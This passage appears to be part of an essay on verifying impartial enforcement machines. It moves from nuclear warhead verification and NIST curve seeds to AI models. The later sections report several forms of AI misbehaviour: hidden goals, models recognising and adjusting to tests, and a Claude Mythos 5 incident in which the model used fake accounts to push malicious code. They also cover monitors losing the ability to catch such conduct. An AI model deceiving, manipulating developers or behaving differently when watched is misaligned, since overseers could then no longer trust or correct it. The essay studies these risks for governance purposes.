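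Good diagrams don't prove that the box matches them. The box will probably sit in the host's country before the inspection, which gives the host a chance to alter it, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Random selection reduces this risk. Suppose the two sides make ten identical boxes, and the inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The host keeps the measured box, the only one that has been near the warhead. If the host has altered one box, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector uses it for the measurement and a 90 per cent chance that it is among the nine. This method assumes that the inspector would recognise an altered box.

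Modern electronics make that hard, because a processor can have billions of transistors and run software that its manufacturer keeps secret. By 2019, after almost thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a barrier that a host would allow near a real warhead and that an inspector would also trust.

Kütt and Glaser therefore built one around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 1970s processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and mapped the whole circuit. The chip's designers are very unlikely to have planned to cheat at a warhead inspection decades later. The computer sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into twelve energy bands and compares the count in each band with the count from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It squares each difference, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. The inspected item passes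 if the total is low enough. In 150 measurements of a matching radioactive source and 150 of one with a little caesium added, the two sets of totals were clearly separate.

A government that makes chips might still be able to tamper with the machine. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn that someone can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor, where a map of the circuit might not show it. They propose a sensor that does not depend on trusted electronics.

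The two sides would also have to negotiate the largest total that passes, because genuine warheads differ with age and manufacture. A state with old or unevenly made warheads would want a looser limit. But each state would sometimes be the host and sometimes the inspector, so each would have reasons to avoid a limit that is too strict or too loose.

### Proving a match without seeing the object

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to verify warheads without ever recording the secret. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

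Their earlier paper explains it with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. In each pair, she pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly matched, but he can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

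With warheads, the inspector counts neutrons. The host secretly preloads a detector with the negative of the picture that a genuine warhead would make. If a genuine warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through to one spot and 700 to another, the host could preload those spots with 3,200 and 4,300. After the measurement every spot reads 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture, whereas a dummy would leave a pattern.

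A dishonest host could preload the negative of the dummy instead. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which one to use on the genuine reference warhead and which on the item being tested. A host who preloads one detector with the wrong negative has an even chance of escaping detection. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five, since the host's chance of escaping detection five times in a row is 1 in 32.

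In simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment with real neutrons that confirmed two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

The method proves only that an item matches the reference warhead, so if the reference is a dummy, other dummies will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference at random from missiles on duty, since a country that put dummies on those missiles would be disarming them.

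### The unexplained seeds

Designers can also lose people's trust by leaving an innocent choice unexplained. In 2000 the American standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign messages and prove who sent them. To fix each curve, the designers had put an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a published scrambling function and used the output. Anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) puts it.

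The scrambling stops a designer from choosing a curve directly, but the designer can still try seeds until one produces a curve with a secret weakness. People had reason to suspect the NSA of this, because the agency had put a backdoor, a hidden way of breaking the security, into another standard (Cook 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how an agency free to choose among 2^70 seeds might have aimed for a hypothetical class of weak curves.

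In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers, using its AI model Claude, found that the NSA had made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves with an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that he rewrote the procedure himself to verify this. The usual story had been that Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who died in 2023, made the seeds from a joke sentence, something like a request for a raise, and then forgot the wording.

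The discovery leaves the NSA very little room to have cheated. Even if it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and any of the first sixteen usable seeds that followed, it would have had only about a billion options. Bernstein and Lange's technique needed about a trillion times as many. The procedure also produces about as many valid seeds that the NSA never published, which remains unexplained.

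The suspicion lasted 26 years, and a few lines in the standard could have prevented most of it. Solinas's story also turned out to be wrong, so even an honest official's memory is less reliable than a written record.

Some designers take their seeds from famous numbers such as π, which nobody can have rigged. But *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) warns that a dishonest designer can search through all the choices the public would accept. With ten famous numbers, ten scrambling functions, ten ways of writing out the digits and ten ways of combining them, a designer could produce 10,000 curves, each with a respectable explanation.

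Two rivals can instead make the seed together. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a sealed copy. They then open both copies and combine the numbers. As long as one of them picked at random, the other could not have steered the result.

A seed can be left to chance because one seed is as good as another, but a machine enforcer would also involve many choices where the outcome matters. No government, for example, would have let chance decide whether Kasavubu or Lumumba counted as "the Government". For such choices, the designers could at least write down their reasons beforehand and record enough for a rival to repeat their work.

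### Checking how a model was trained

An AI model is easier to inspect than a warhead in one respect. It is a file of numbers, and each government can compute a short fingerprint of the file to confirm that it is the version they approved. But inspectors can compare a warhead with one known to be genuine, and nobody has a model known to be impartial. Random selection does not help against a design fault either, because all ten copies will have it. For example, a developer may have given the model a hidden loyalty, which is a tendency to favour one party in circumstances that tests are unlikely to cover.

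The governments could instead check how the developer trained the model. During training, the developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. An inspector would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training for each one and check whether the result matched the saved copy from the end of that interval.

If the inspector repeats 100 of 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly changed the data in ten, the inspector has about a 65 per cent chance of checking at least one of those ten. If the developer changed only one, the chance is 10 per cent. Repeating a tenth of a large model's training would also be expensive. Different computers give slightly different results, so the governments would have to agree on how close a match must be, as they would for warheads.

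They could also train the model together, with engineers from both sides watching from start to finish. That would catch more, but each side would learn how the other builds its models, which both may consider a military secret. As with the warheads, an inspection thorough enough to satisfy one government might reveal too much for the other to accept.

Even a perfect check shows only that the model was built from the declared data, which can be accurate and still lead to wrong conclusions. The Nevada formula made legal Soviet tests look illegal even though it came from real measurements, and a Soviet inspector who repeated those measurements would have got the same misleading answer.

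### Looking for hidden aims

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal to test whether auditors could find it. Four teams investigated. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and they found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. A government allowed only to question its rival's finished machine would be in the same position.

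Anthropic knew what it had hidden, so it could check the teams' answers. Nobody could check the findings of a real enforcer's auditors this way, so the auditors would not know whether they had missed something.

Interpretability researchers build tools meant to read a model's aims from its internal activity, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. Rival governments would also have to trust whoever built the tools. Kütt and Glaser avoided most of that problem by choosing a chip simple enough for people to understand completely, but nobody knows how to make a capable AI system that simple.

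### Models that suspect a test

Random selection protects a warhead inspector because the box behaves the same whether the inspector is going to use it or dismantle it. Some machines, however, behave differently when they are tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them.

AI models can recognise tests without being designed to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in situations meant to show whether it behaves as intended. The model considered that it might be in a test in 96 per cent of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

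A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

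This gap has already caused a disagreement. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. The United States and China are unlikely to settle such a question if a developer and a friendly government's testers can't.

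Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Governments could not rely on such a model's account of what it would do, and an enforcer that mistook a real crisis for an exercise could do great damage without being disloyal.

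Governments could hide each real dispute among a hundred invented ones, with the names and places changed, so that the machine could not tell which was real. Random selection would then work again. This method might suit a machine that judges written evidence, but it would not suit one that commands troops, because nobody can keep producing convincing fictional wars.

Each government could also watch the enforcer with its own AI monitor, so they would not have to agree on one. Companies already use one model to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many of these techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster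 than the researchers had expected.

### Updates and the off switch

Governments that cannot be sure how a machine will behave will want to be able to correct or stop it. They will need to update it anyway, because engineers will find security holes and cheats will learn what it fails to detect.

Engineers can design the machine to accept an update only if every bloc has digitally signed it. Each bloc could then veto repairs, as each nuclear power could have vetoed new detection methods under the test-ban plan. If each of three blocs independently approved four updates in five, only about half would pass, by the same arithmetic as for the three-man council.

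The blocs might instead each build an enforcer and act only when all the machines reach the same decision. No bloc would have to trust another's engineers. But if the machine built in Moscow never rules against Moscow, the Soviet veto returns, and it is harder to criticise because it looks like a technical result.

The effect of a shutdown rule depends largely on what happens when the blocs disagree. If the machine runs until all of them agree to stop it, any one bloc can keep a dangerous machine running, but if it stops unless all of them agree to renew it, any one bloc can shut it down.

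A compromise would let any bloc pause the machine briefly. If each of three blocs could call three one-week pauses a year, together they could stop it for 63 days, or 17 per cent of the year, and a state planning to cheat would time its pauses to hide the cheating. The pauses would do less harm if the machine stopped acting but kept recording, much as the negotiators on Laos made investigations easier to approve than recommendations.

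Before approving an update, the blocs could run the old and new versions on the same thousand imaginary disputes and see which rulings changed. This would help expose a biased update. Each government would also learn whether it stood to gain or lose from the update, and one that stood to lose could demand something in return for its approval.

Even with all of these rules, the state where the machine is located has an advantage, because it can cut off the electricity or send soldiers into the building. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* describes a way to use radio waves to check from a distance that nobody has moved objects in a storage room by more than a few millimetres. A similar method might let the other states detect that someone had touched the equipment, but it could not stop soldiers from entering the building.

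### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Governments could avoid the repeated vetoes by requiring unanimity only when they adopt the rules, and then letting the machine apply them without further approval. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended a similar approach to constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that people who can't predict how a rule will affect them can all agree to it, even if it later lets a majority overrule some of them.

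Suppose that whenever a rule is applied to a dispute, one state gains 3 units and the other loses 1. Once a dispute has begun, the state that is about to lose will veto the rule. Before any dispute, a state that expects to lose half the time will accept the rule, because it expects an average gain of 1 per dispute. If it expects to lose with probability p, its average gain is 3(1 − p) − p, or 3 − 4p, so it will accept unless it expects to lose more than three disputes in four.

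The test-ban talks give this argument some support, since the negotiators shortened the Soviet list of vetoes mostly by settling disputed matters in advance. The limit for warhead inspections is another promising case, because each state will both inspect and be inspected.

But states often know in advance which side of a rule they will be on. The American proposal of 1960 to allow small underground tests would have helped the country that was better at small weapons, and both governments could work out which one that was. A state that hides more weapons than its rival can predict that better inspection will mostly hurt it. Rules agreed in advance also cover only the disputes that somebody foresaw. The Congo mandate, for example, had no rule for two rival claimants to the government.

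States can also turn against a rule once it starts to hurt them. The Soviet Union voted for the Congo mandate in July 1960, stopped recognising the Secretary-General who carried it out seven months later, and refused to pay its share of the cost. France, which had abstained, also refused to pay. If a machine could hold governments to what they had signed, they would be more careful about signing. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that when states expect an agreement to last, they bargain harder over its terms, which can delay or prevent the agreement.

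Governments could lower the stakes by adopting the rules for five years at a time. A state that disliked the results could then wait for the rules to expire instead of breaking them. But by the time they expired, every government would know who had won and lost under them, and the losers would have little reason to renew them.
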